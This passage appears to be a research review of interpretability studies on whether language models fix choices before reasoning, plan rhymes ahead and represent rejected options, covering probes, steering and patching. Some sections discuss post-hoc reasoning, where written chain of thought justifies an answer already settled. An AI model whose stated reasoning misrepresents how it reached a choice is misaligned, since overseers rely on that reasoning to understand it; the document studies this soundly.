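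If the reasoning only justified a choice that was already fixed, steering should flip that choice about as often when the model doesn't reason. For Qwen3-4B, steering without reasoning flipped the choice less often in all four comparisons, and less than half as often on When2Call. But a model that reasons writes more tokens and so receives the vector more often, which could explain the difference. Steering only up to the first reasoning token would be a much better test of whether the early state drives what follows.

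### Choosing a tool and needing one

The probe may also be detecting whether a suitable tool exists, rather than the model's choice to call one. If a model responded correctly in all the BFCL cases, it would call a tool exactly when a suitable one was listed. The labels "the model called a tool" and "a suitable tool exists" would then always match, and no probe score could separate them. Only cases where the model makes a mistake can do that. For example, if the model calls a volume control to play a song, a probe that detects the choice should predict a call, but a probe that detects whether a suitable tool exists should not. Esakkiraja and colleagues give no separate score for such cases.

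They also trained and tested each probe within a single benchmark, using five-fold cross-validation, and do not report testing a probe from one benchmark on the other. They do not compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. The paper has no section on limitations, although they acknowledge in the discussion that steering failed in many cases.

The steering results don't settle the question either. A vector that made an unsuitable tool seem suitable would also induce tool calls, while a vector from a true-or-false task would not. In the "Baby Shark" case, the steered text does treat the volume control as a way to play the song.

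*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's behavior can differ from what a task requires. A working tool is always available in the paper's 18 test environments, but the model needs it only for some tasks. Easy tasks include simple sums and the capital of France, while hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented events. To label the tasks, the researchers made each model answer without tools and marked a tool as necessary if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe on the combined activations from all layers at the last token of the prompt.

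On 2,250 new tasks, the probes predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Visible features such as the size of the numbers could explain part of this performance, but the scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so the probes weren't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. Yet the models called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

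Before a model acts, its activations can contain good information about whether it needs a tool, yet the model may call one it doesn't need. The label here is a forecast in the sense used above, because it records whether the model would fail without the tool. A probe trained on it predicts need rather than the choice to call a tool, although probes for either can have an AUROC of about 0.95. Sun and colleagues improved the models' behaviour by acting on the forecast themselves. When the probe predicted that a model could manage alone, they started its response with a sentence saying that it would solve the task directly. This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. That the models needed this help suggests they had been making poor use of the information.

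Researchers also can't assume that a model reaches a correct choice through the intermediate steps they have labelled, such as working out whether a tool fits. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave AI systems records of an agent at work and asked them separately for the best next action and for facts about the situation, such as what the agent was carrying or which sub-goals it had completed. When the six most accurate systems got at least one of these facts wrong, they still chose a correct action 62 to 70% of the time. Some of the facts may not have mattered for the action, however, and the study didn't look at activations. Answers to separate questions don't reveal how a system reached its choice.

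### Answers fixed in advance

Probes can also predict choices other than tool calls early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for "pre-committed" answers, which a model determines before it writes its reasoning. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a social action is acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The models had been trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. "Yes" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so that the probes could not just detect a preference for one letter.

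A difference-of-means probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social actions, for every model. It scored 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. This is roughly what we would expect if the models can answer the easier questions immediately but have to work out the harder ones in writing. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms.

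Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They take this as evidence that the models usually form the answer before the reasoning, but a model could also work out the answer only when it has to give it, without relying on the reasoning. This may have happened with Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, where removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers they checked, yet the probe for that model scored only 0.69.

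Next they replaced the reasoning with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. This gives some idea of how settled an answer is, and the results differ sharply between two tasks on which the probes did almost perfectly:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
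| Social actions | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |

The probe can't distinguish an answer that misleading reasoning usually overturns from one that usually survives it. One could reasonably object that people also change their minds when they come to believe something false, and that these models wouldn't have written the misleading text themselves. So these reversals don't prove that there was no decision, but they do show that an AUROC near 1.0 is little evidence of how firmly a model holds to its answer.

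For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions at right angles to it. Strong steering in random directions also changed up to about half the answers, as expected if it reduced a model to guessing. Here too, Cox and colleagues kept adding the vector until the model had given its answer, and they acknowledge that it may have acted directly on the answer word. They take no position on whether steering alters a commitment the model had already made.

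Some of the steered reasoning fits their account well. To support a steered answer about a free throw, one model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. These two kinds of case were a minority in a random sample of 200 steered wrong answers. The judging model found false premises with a conclusion that followed from them in 47 answers, and true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow in 40. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either, which looks more like damaged reasoning than skilful rationalisation.

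Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes detect concepts like plausibility, which determine the answer in context, rather than "my answer is yes". When they checked which words the direction made more likely, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The difference between recognising that something is impossible and selecting the answer "impossible" hardly matters for a factual question, but it matters much more for actions, because a model can have the information that it doesn't need a tool and still call one.

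### A choice that appears late

Mendi and Bent (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Why2Speak*. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice in only about 13% of the data, for example when the group had accepted a wrong fact.

Before the model began reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw just the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little or nothing. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

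That final score is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have written down its conclusion by then, and the probe may be detecting that text. The low early scores are more informative, and the model's behaviour supports them. When the same model had to respond without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so there was no sensible choice for a probe to find at the start. The probes could, however, detect the kind of situation before the model had made its choice. They identified which of five kinds of help the conversation called for with a balanced accuracy of 51% before the reasoning and 34% after it, where random guessing would give 20%.

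Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 28% of the choices, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. The first half of the real reasoning therefore preserved some choices that filler did not. The effect is modest, but it is evidence that the content of the reasoning influences the choice.

Their data also show how easily a probe can appear to find an early signal that isn't there. Many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, while the moments for speaking came from constructed scenarios, so a probe trained on the mixture could score well by telling the two sources apart. When the researchers compared only conversations of the same type, most of the apparent early signal disappeared. The BFCL test of tool calls is built the same way, since the requests that call for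 a tool come from one part of the benchmark and the others come from another.

The finding rests on only 196 cases with shortened, three-line conversations. Full conversations showed a modest early signal beyond what could be predicted from the words, and a probe trained on the short versions did little better than chance on the full ones.

### Why the timing differs

| Study | Models | What the probe predicts | AUROC before reasoning |
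|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Whether the model calls a tool | Above 0.90 |
| Sun and colleagues | Six Qwen3 and Llama models | Whether the model fails without a tool | 0.89–0.96 |
| Cox and colleagues | Five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models | Whether the final answer is yes or no | 0.69–1.00 |
| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Whether the model speaks | 0.66 |
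| Mendi and Bent | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to answer directly | Whether the model speaks | 0.997 |

The position of the probe explains little of the difference in scores, since all four teams measured at or near the end of the prompt. The prompts did differ, and those of Cox and colleagues included four worked examples, which may have prepared the model for the kind of answer to come. The controls differed more. Mendi and Bent, who had the strictest, chose the layer using only training data, compared similar conversations and reported how well the words alone could predict the decision. Stricter controls might lower some of the other teams' scores.

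Controls can't explain the last row of the table. After the same Qwen3-8B was trained further to give its decision on this task without reasoning, its choice could be read almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, while a classifier using only the words scored 0.621. So the task doesn't by itself prevent an early choice. How a model was trained and whether it reasons before responding also matter.

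Models trained to reason may leave their choices until later. Cox and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its probe scores were considerably lower than those of the other five models on every task except anachronisms, where they exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering hardly worked better than a random push, so there is little evidence that the early signal controlled the answer, although it predicted the answer well.

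But Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, and they could accurately predict its tool calls before it reasoned, at both medium and high reasoning effort. They didn't try to steer it, because its architecture would have required a different technique. The early signal can therefore be strong for one kind of choice and weaker for another, even in the same reasoning model. The model may decide on tool calls early, but task fit could also explain the signal. Whether a listed tool matches the request is often clear from the prompt, while a logical deduction takes several steps. The tasks of Sun and colleagues would be good for separating these explanations, because each one has a suitable tool available. If a probe could predict which tasks a model will use the tool on, among tasks where the need for it is the same, it would be detecting more than fit or need.

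## Plans: what counts as planning ahead, and how widely it is found

The fourth claim on the ladder is that a state belongs to a plan, meaning it represents a later output and shapes the steps leading to it. A model may settle on an answer early, as some seemed to do on yes-or-no questions, without writing anything that prepares for it. Researchers have looked for plans mostly in short phrases and lines of verse, where they know which later word the earlier ones have to fit. Some conclude that even very small models plan ahead, and others that much larger ones rarely do.

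### A strict definition

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives the strictest definition, under which a model plans only if it has a representation that causes it to write both a later word or concept and the earlier text that makes it fit. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, split this into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write the later word, which must be at least two tokens away. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write something in between that prepares for that word.

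Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If deleting that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, this is forward planning. But the next word will be "is" whatever the capital is called, so the representation probably does nothing to produce that word, which means there is no backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's main example does require preparation. They gave Qwen3 models the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", after a similar completed sentence that showed the format. The natural continuation is "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", a model needs some information about the noun that will follow.

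The researchers used transcoders to find out how the models did this. A transcoder is an extra network trained to reproduce the output of one of a model's MLPs through a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input. Here the list had 163,840 numbers per layer. Researchers call each number a feature and name it after the text that activates it most strongly. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at the word "is". They activated features that promote words beginning with "acc", and those activated features that promote "an".

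The test set had 353 descriptions that called for "a" and 105 that called for "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Of the five models whose features Hanna and Ameisen examined, only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Where a model had succeeded, they set the features for the planned noun to zero, and "an" became less likely. Where it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on cases that called for "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs to anticipate the noun only to write "an" instead.

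The accounting features promote "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly because their vectors happen to point towards it. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, the effects were much weaker. They also used a second task to address the possibility that the model stores "an accountant" as one unit, like a long word. In this task, a model is given a text in which there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Models are unlikely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. The smallest models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

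These experiments are good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead and not in every case. In a similar Spanish task, where the models had to choose between *el* and *la*, Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the upcoming noun, and changing them had little effect.

### When predictability is planning

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use "planning" much more loosely in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on a model's activations at the prompt to predict attributes of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would feature, the answer to a multiple-choice question and the model's confidence. They conclude from the probes' success that models plan their responses before writing them.

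Hanna and Ameisen object that many outputs are predictable even if the model hasn't planned them. A model that continues 0, 2, 4, 6 will write 20 a little later, and a probe could easily learn to predict this, but the model only has to add two to the last number at each step.

Hanna and Ameisen also repeated one of Dong and colleagues' experiments. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt then predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, which both groups tested, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score between 0 and 1, and random guessing among four animals would give about 0.25. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at this token, at every layer, with those from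 a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

So the activation that predicted the animal mostly didn't control it. The animal may have come from the story's first sentence, which was still in the model's context. If a story opens on a farm, a probe can predict a cow from the farm even if the model doesn't select the cow until it has to name an animal. Even in the few stories where the animal switched, the text before it was usually too generic to count as preparation. One story had "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many animals.

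This retest covered only one of the attributes, and others may differ. For instance, a model could plan the length of its answer. To show this, researchers would have to alter the state that predicts length and find that the model covered fewer points from the start, instead of writing as before and stopping early. It's unclear what preparing for an attribute such as confidence would mean.

### Rhyming couplets

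A rhyming couplet leaves more room for planning than "an accountant" does. The first line sets the rhyme, and the model has to produce a matching word perhaps eight tokens later but can choose the words in between. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

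Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line dropped the comparison with an animal as well as the word "rabbit", as backward planning predicts. When they injected a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", the model often ended the line with it. According to Jacopin's summary in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), the injected word appeared in the line in 70% of 25 poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they investigated.

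Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment, because the model's weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore developed a simpler version and ran it on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". They steered the models with the difference-of-means vector between two families, multiplied by 1.5, at a single token near the end of the first line. For each model and pair of families, they used the layer and token where steering worked best.

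The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The main exceptions were two small models that rhymed poorly anyway. In one couplet, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", the model instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models of this size.

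### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In all 23 models, steering worked at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because steering at "wing" may do much the same as replacing it with "light" in the prompt. "Wing" has its sound whether or not a second line follows, and any model that rhymes with it must use that sound. The result shows that the models use the first line, which we could have guessed because they rhyme.

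Steering at the newline is more informative, because a newline has no sound. If changing the activation there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information to the newline that it later uses. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both positions with probes and activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could predict the rhyming word from the newline. They compared the newline with the first token of the second line to check that this wasn't true of every position. The newline's advantage grew with model size, from 0.11 to 0.38 in Gemma-3, and was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family.

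For patching, they used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They patched activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". After patching, one second line ended "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations at all layers at once.

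| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word (%) | Rhyme changed by patching the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, patching the rhyme word stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to affect it. The newline's effect peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the newline. Changing only what these heads copied changed the rhyme in 57% of cases.

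In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme could be decoded at the newline, but there was almost no sign that the models used it there. They may store the information as a by-product of attending to the previous word, much as BERT seemed to store phrase boundaries it hardly used. The patching result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Ma and Rui changed the activations at the newline but left "fright" in place, so a model that drew on both might still have taken its rhyme from "fright". The near-zero effect shows that the information at the newline can't override the rhyme word, but it could still make a small contribution.

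The result for Gemma-3-27B is more secure, despite the small number of prompts, because Maar and colleagues found it with steering vectors and Ma and Rui then found it with the same method on a different set of lines. But Ma and Rui scored only whether the rhyme changed, and their prompts supplied the first few words of the second line. Their experiment therefore shows forward planning and leaves open whether the model prepares for its rhyme.

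### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words of a line prepare for its rhyme. They took a second line that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the ending. Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme with "brick", so if it still does so unusually often, the rest of the second line must lead towards that rhyme. Every model produced rhyming words more often than chance. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards theirs.

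Subject matter could explain part of this. First lines ending in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may end in "light" even if the model never planned a rhyme. The steering results weaken this explanation, because the steered lines follow first lines written for a different rhyme family. But the steering vector is an average over lines that end in, say, "-ight", so it may carry some of their typical subjects as well as their sound.

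A closer look at Gemma2 9B gives clearer evidence. The model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and would normally have continued with "every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards "-ain" at the newline, "sun and rain" became the more likely ending. They measured the difference in logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities) between the first words of these endings. Without steering, the difference was −2.6, so "sun" was about 13 times less likely than "every". With steering, it was 5.48, so "sun" was about 240 times more likely. "Sun" doesn't rhyme with anything here. It becomes likely because it leads to "rain", so this example satisfies both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

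Two attention heads accounted for most of the effect. When Maar and colleagues gave these heads their outputs from the steered model and left the rest of the model unsteered, the difference rose from −2.6 to 4.61, which is 89% of the way to its value under steering. In the other three couplets they analysed, the figure ranged from 59 to 93%.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen3 models and mostly didn't find it. Their feature circuits suggest that the rhyme has little influence on how these models start the second line. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line break cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success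 rate of up to 60%. The words in the middle of the line changed too.

To find out whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. When they stopped steering, the model completed the altered line with the original rhyme almost 60% of the time. If the changes had prepared for the new rhyme, the altered line should have produced it more often than the original line in the first test, and returned to the original rhyme less often in the second.

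Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over two or three words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". The researchers also used such features to steer models in the middle of children's stories, and sometimes got natural phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even in the largest model they tested, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted the preceding words to it. With "sun and rain", the model may likewise be anticipating a familiar phrase rather than the whole line.

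### Six methods that failed

Jacopin used much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and his conclusion seems to contradict that of Maar and colleagues. He tried six ways of redirecting the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B, including difference vectors and activation patching, and none produced the target word. A difference vector turned "Paris" into "Berlin" in a test of factual recall, so the method itself worked. He could change the rhyme only by using features from a cross-layer transcoder, the type of transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues had used.

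In Jacopin's main example, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth broke off at "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed the features for words like "about" and injected one for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 46% when he did this at the last position, but stayed at about 0.000005% at every other position. He originally presented this as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. In a corrected version from July 2026, he acknowledges that the injection works at the final token of the prompt, and that the newline has no causal effect in these models.

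Given this correction, the experiment doesn't show planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The rhyme is the very next word the model predicts after the final token, so nothing comes in between that could prepare for it. Jacopin also chose his features by how closely their output vectors matched those of particular words. Injecting such a feature right before the model writes its next word would tend to raise that word's probability whether or not the model had planned anything. Even so, the injected word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and word.

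The six failures are also less surprising than they first appear, and they are compatible with Maar and colleagues' results. Jacopin points out that he counted a success only if one exact word became the model's top prediction, and that the failed methods added a new rhyme without suppressing the old one. Maar and colleagues accepted any word in the rhyme family, and they mostly intervened at the end of the first line instead of right before the rhyme.

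### What the studies disagree about

| Study | Models | Where the intervention worked | Did the rhyme change? | Did the line prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | In 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in a few published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Last word of line one; newline in two model types | About as often as the models normally rhymed | More than chance |
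| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | End of line one | About 40% in the larger models | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Last word of line one; newline in Gemma-3-27B | Up to 67% at the newline | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Token just before the rhyme | Rarely, but strongly in some cases | No words in between |

The disagreement is mostly about how to define planning and which positions in the text to examine. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because steering at the last word works in every model they tested. Ma and Rui found much the same effect at the last word, but they describe it as the model "conditioning" on that word. They reserve "planning site" for a position where altering the rhyme information changes the output, and they focus on the newline. The two teams agree about Gemma 27B at the newline.

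Models also differ, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. Gemma2 9B uses the newline, while Llama-3.1-70B, almost eight times as large, doesn't seem to. Nobody has shown what in the architecture or training of some Gemma models causes this. The choice of tool matters less, since Ma and Rui found the same pattern across their three largest models with both patching and steering.

The remaining disagreement is over whether Qwen3 models prepare for their rhymes. The two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen steered the model while keeping the first line in place, and both the steering and the first line push the model towards a rhyme strongly enough to hide a weak influence from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the middle, so even a weak influence would show. Both findings could be right if Qwen3 models prepare a little. Running both tests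 on the same lines would settle this.

### Beyond couplets

Ma and Rui also tested how well probes could predict later tokens in ordinary text. They let the models continue passages sampled from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and trained probes to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than predictions based only on how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average, and the probes predicted it far more accurately than they predicted tokens at that distance in ordinary text.

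This suggests that couplets are unusual and don't show that models generally represent their words a line in advance. But the control tests only for exact tokens. A model could represent that its paragraph will end with an objection before it has chosen any of the words, and these probes would miss it. The control also used arbitrary positions, whereas the end of a line of verse is an obvious place to collect information about what comes next.

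Models also seem to use different mechanisms to plan for different tasks. Maar and colleagues extended their method to questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. But in Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little to these answers. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in their training data. A rhyme plan is therefore weak evidence that a model plans its arguments or its actions.

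Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared planning across tasks without choosing a target word. They studied artificial grammars, path-finding problems and natural text, and asked how far ahead a model's computations look (the planning horizon) and whether it keeps track of alternatives (branch awareness). They trained a network to summarise a block of activations as one of a limited number of codes. They then measured how much the code A for the activations before the output reveals about the code B for later ones:

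I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is mutual information, summed over all pairs of codes. It is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms) if A and B each take two values equally often and always match, and 0 if they are unrelated.

The horizon depended on the task. When a task required looking ahead, the activations before the output shared information with those for tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't write, and how much they contained varied with the task's difficulty and the model's quality. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku could end a line with "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit".

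But mutual information has the same weakness as a probe. If a model counts up in twos from a random starting number, its early activations will reveal a lot about its later ones, even though it isn't planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within the same setting. Their results show where it would be worth looking for planning, but it would take interventions to establish whether planning occurs.

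Larger or differently trained models may plan further ahead than these. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning increased with size, though their feature analysis stopped at 14 billion parameters. They also suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to prepare. During training, a model that predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" in the text, so it never has to deal with its mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from whatever it wrote. The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed so far. Maar and colleagues found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models, but in Hanna and Ameisen's tests the base models were slightly better at choosing "an", and the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is".

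## Options not taken: what an experiment must control

To deliberate, a model has to represent options it then rejects. The output usually doesn't show whether it did. If the purchasing model recommends supplier A, it may have compared A with B, followed a habit of picking A, or taken the first name on the list, and all three could produce the same memo. Researchers therefore have to look for a representation of B inside the model. This is harder than predicting a choice, because a probe can often identify the rejected option from information about the chosen one alone.

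### Rats at a junction

The idea for such experiments comes from research on rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place, so researchers who record many of them can estimate its location from their activity. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this while rats ran through mazes with T-junctions. As the rats made a decision, the estimated location moved ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. Redish (2016), in *Vicarious trial and error*, connects these sweeps with a behaviour that psychologists named in the 1930s, in which rats pause at a junction and look back and forth as if deliberating. At other times, rats carry on as if they had already decided.

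Later recordings suggest that a rat can represent a path without choosing it. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded place cells in 12 rats that had to choose between a left and a right arm. Before a rat turned, when both arms were still possible futures, the cells could alternate regularly between representing one and the other, with each cycle lasting about an eighth of a second. This commonly happened while the rats were running fast, without looking back and forth, and the activity did not reliably predict which way they would turn. Some cycles also included the possibility of turning back, according to Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures*, though the rats had no obvious reason to consider it.

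The answer also depends on which brain area researchers record and which timescale they analyse. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021) recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of nine rats. Before the choice point, fast sequences in the hippocampus represented the two paths about equally, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the choice. Slower activity, lasting seconds, predicted the choice in both areas. A researcher who had recorded only fast hippocampal sequences might have concluded that the rat was still undecided.

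*Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the question to language models and separates three claims that the word "deliberation" combines. The first is that the model has information about what would follow from an option (content). The second is that the model constructs or updates that information while choosing (computation). The third is that the information contributes to the choice (causal guidance). The recordings by Kay and colleagues are good evidence of content, but they don't show that the content guided the turn.

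### A maze in words

Sion's experiments test whether a probe can find the second state on the rejected path in a model's activation just before the model answers. They use small mazes described as lists of rules, each with two opening moves, A and B, that start separate paths. In an invented example in the same format, A leads to *mip*, *mip* to *tev*, *tev* to *dal*, and *dal* to an end state worth 9 points. B leads to *kor*, *kor* to *lun*, *lun* to *sab*, and *sab* to an end state worth 4 points. The model has to answer with a single letter, and the right answer is A, so the probe's target is *lun*.

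The original target was the end state of the rejected path. In all 300 pilot mazes audited, this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by comparing two numbers. An intermediate state is harder to find this way, but a program can still find it by tracing the rules back from the lowest reward.

Before training any probes, Sion checked that the models could do the task. If a model picks A or B nearly at random, failing to find the rejected path in its activations means very little. The screening mazes had two-step paths, and random guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3-4B got 56% right, Qwen3-32B 61% and OLMo-3.1-32B 55%, so Sion excluded all three. Gemma-4-31B-it got all 40 right, then 60 out of 60 in a separate check. On four-step mazes like the one above, it got 48 out of 60.

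Correct answers don't show that the model examined both paths. It could have found the highest reward in the prompt and traced the rules back to A without following B. So even a model that always answers correctly may not represent *lun* as part of a path it turned down.

The probe had to choose among the six intermediate states, which it did by scoring each name c:

s(c) = zᵀUVᵀe(c)

Here z is the activation before the answer and e(c) is a vector for the name. U and V are trained weight matrices. In the version selected for the test, they reduce each vector to eight numbers. The score is high when the two lists of numbers match, and the probe picks the name with the highest score.

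Sion tested the probe on pairs of related mazes. In each pair, the rejected path differed but the best opening move was the same. The probe had to find the right state in both mazes. Independent guesses among six names would succeed in 1 of 36 pairs, or about 0.028.

### A failed test

Sion preregistered the main test, which means fixing the method and the criterion for success in advance. The test mazes had new names and structures, and Sion evaluated the probes on them only once. To pass, the probe had to beat four baselines, with a 95% confidence interval above zero for each difference. On the 293 pairs in which Gemma had chosen correctly both times, the results were:

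| Method | Pairs with both states correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activation before the answer | 0.020 |
| Probe on the average embedding of the prompt | 0.000 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.020 |
| Elimination using probes for other states | about 0.020 |
| Seven features of the text, plus the model's choice of A or B | 0.195 |

The probe beat only the average embedding. The most useful comparison is with the baseline in the last row, which succeeds about seven times as often as random guessing without using activations or tracing any path through the maze. If the probe had scored 0.195 and Sion had compared it only with chance, the result would have looked like good evidence that the model represents the path it rejects.

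Preregistration mattered here because it was tempting to change the method after the probe scored only 0.030 on its development data, compared with 0.156 for the text baseline. Sion could have tried other layers or another kind of probe until something worked, but the rules didn't allow this before the test. The later experiments changed the probe, so Sion labels them exploratory.

### Finding the answer by elimination

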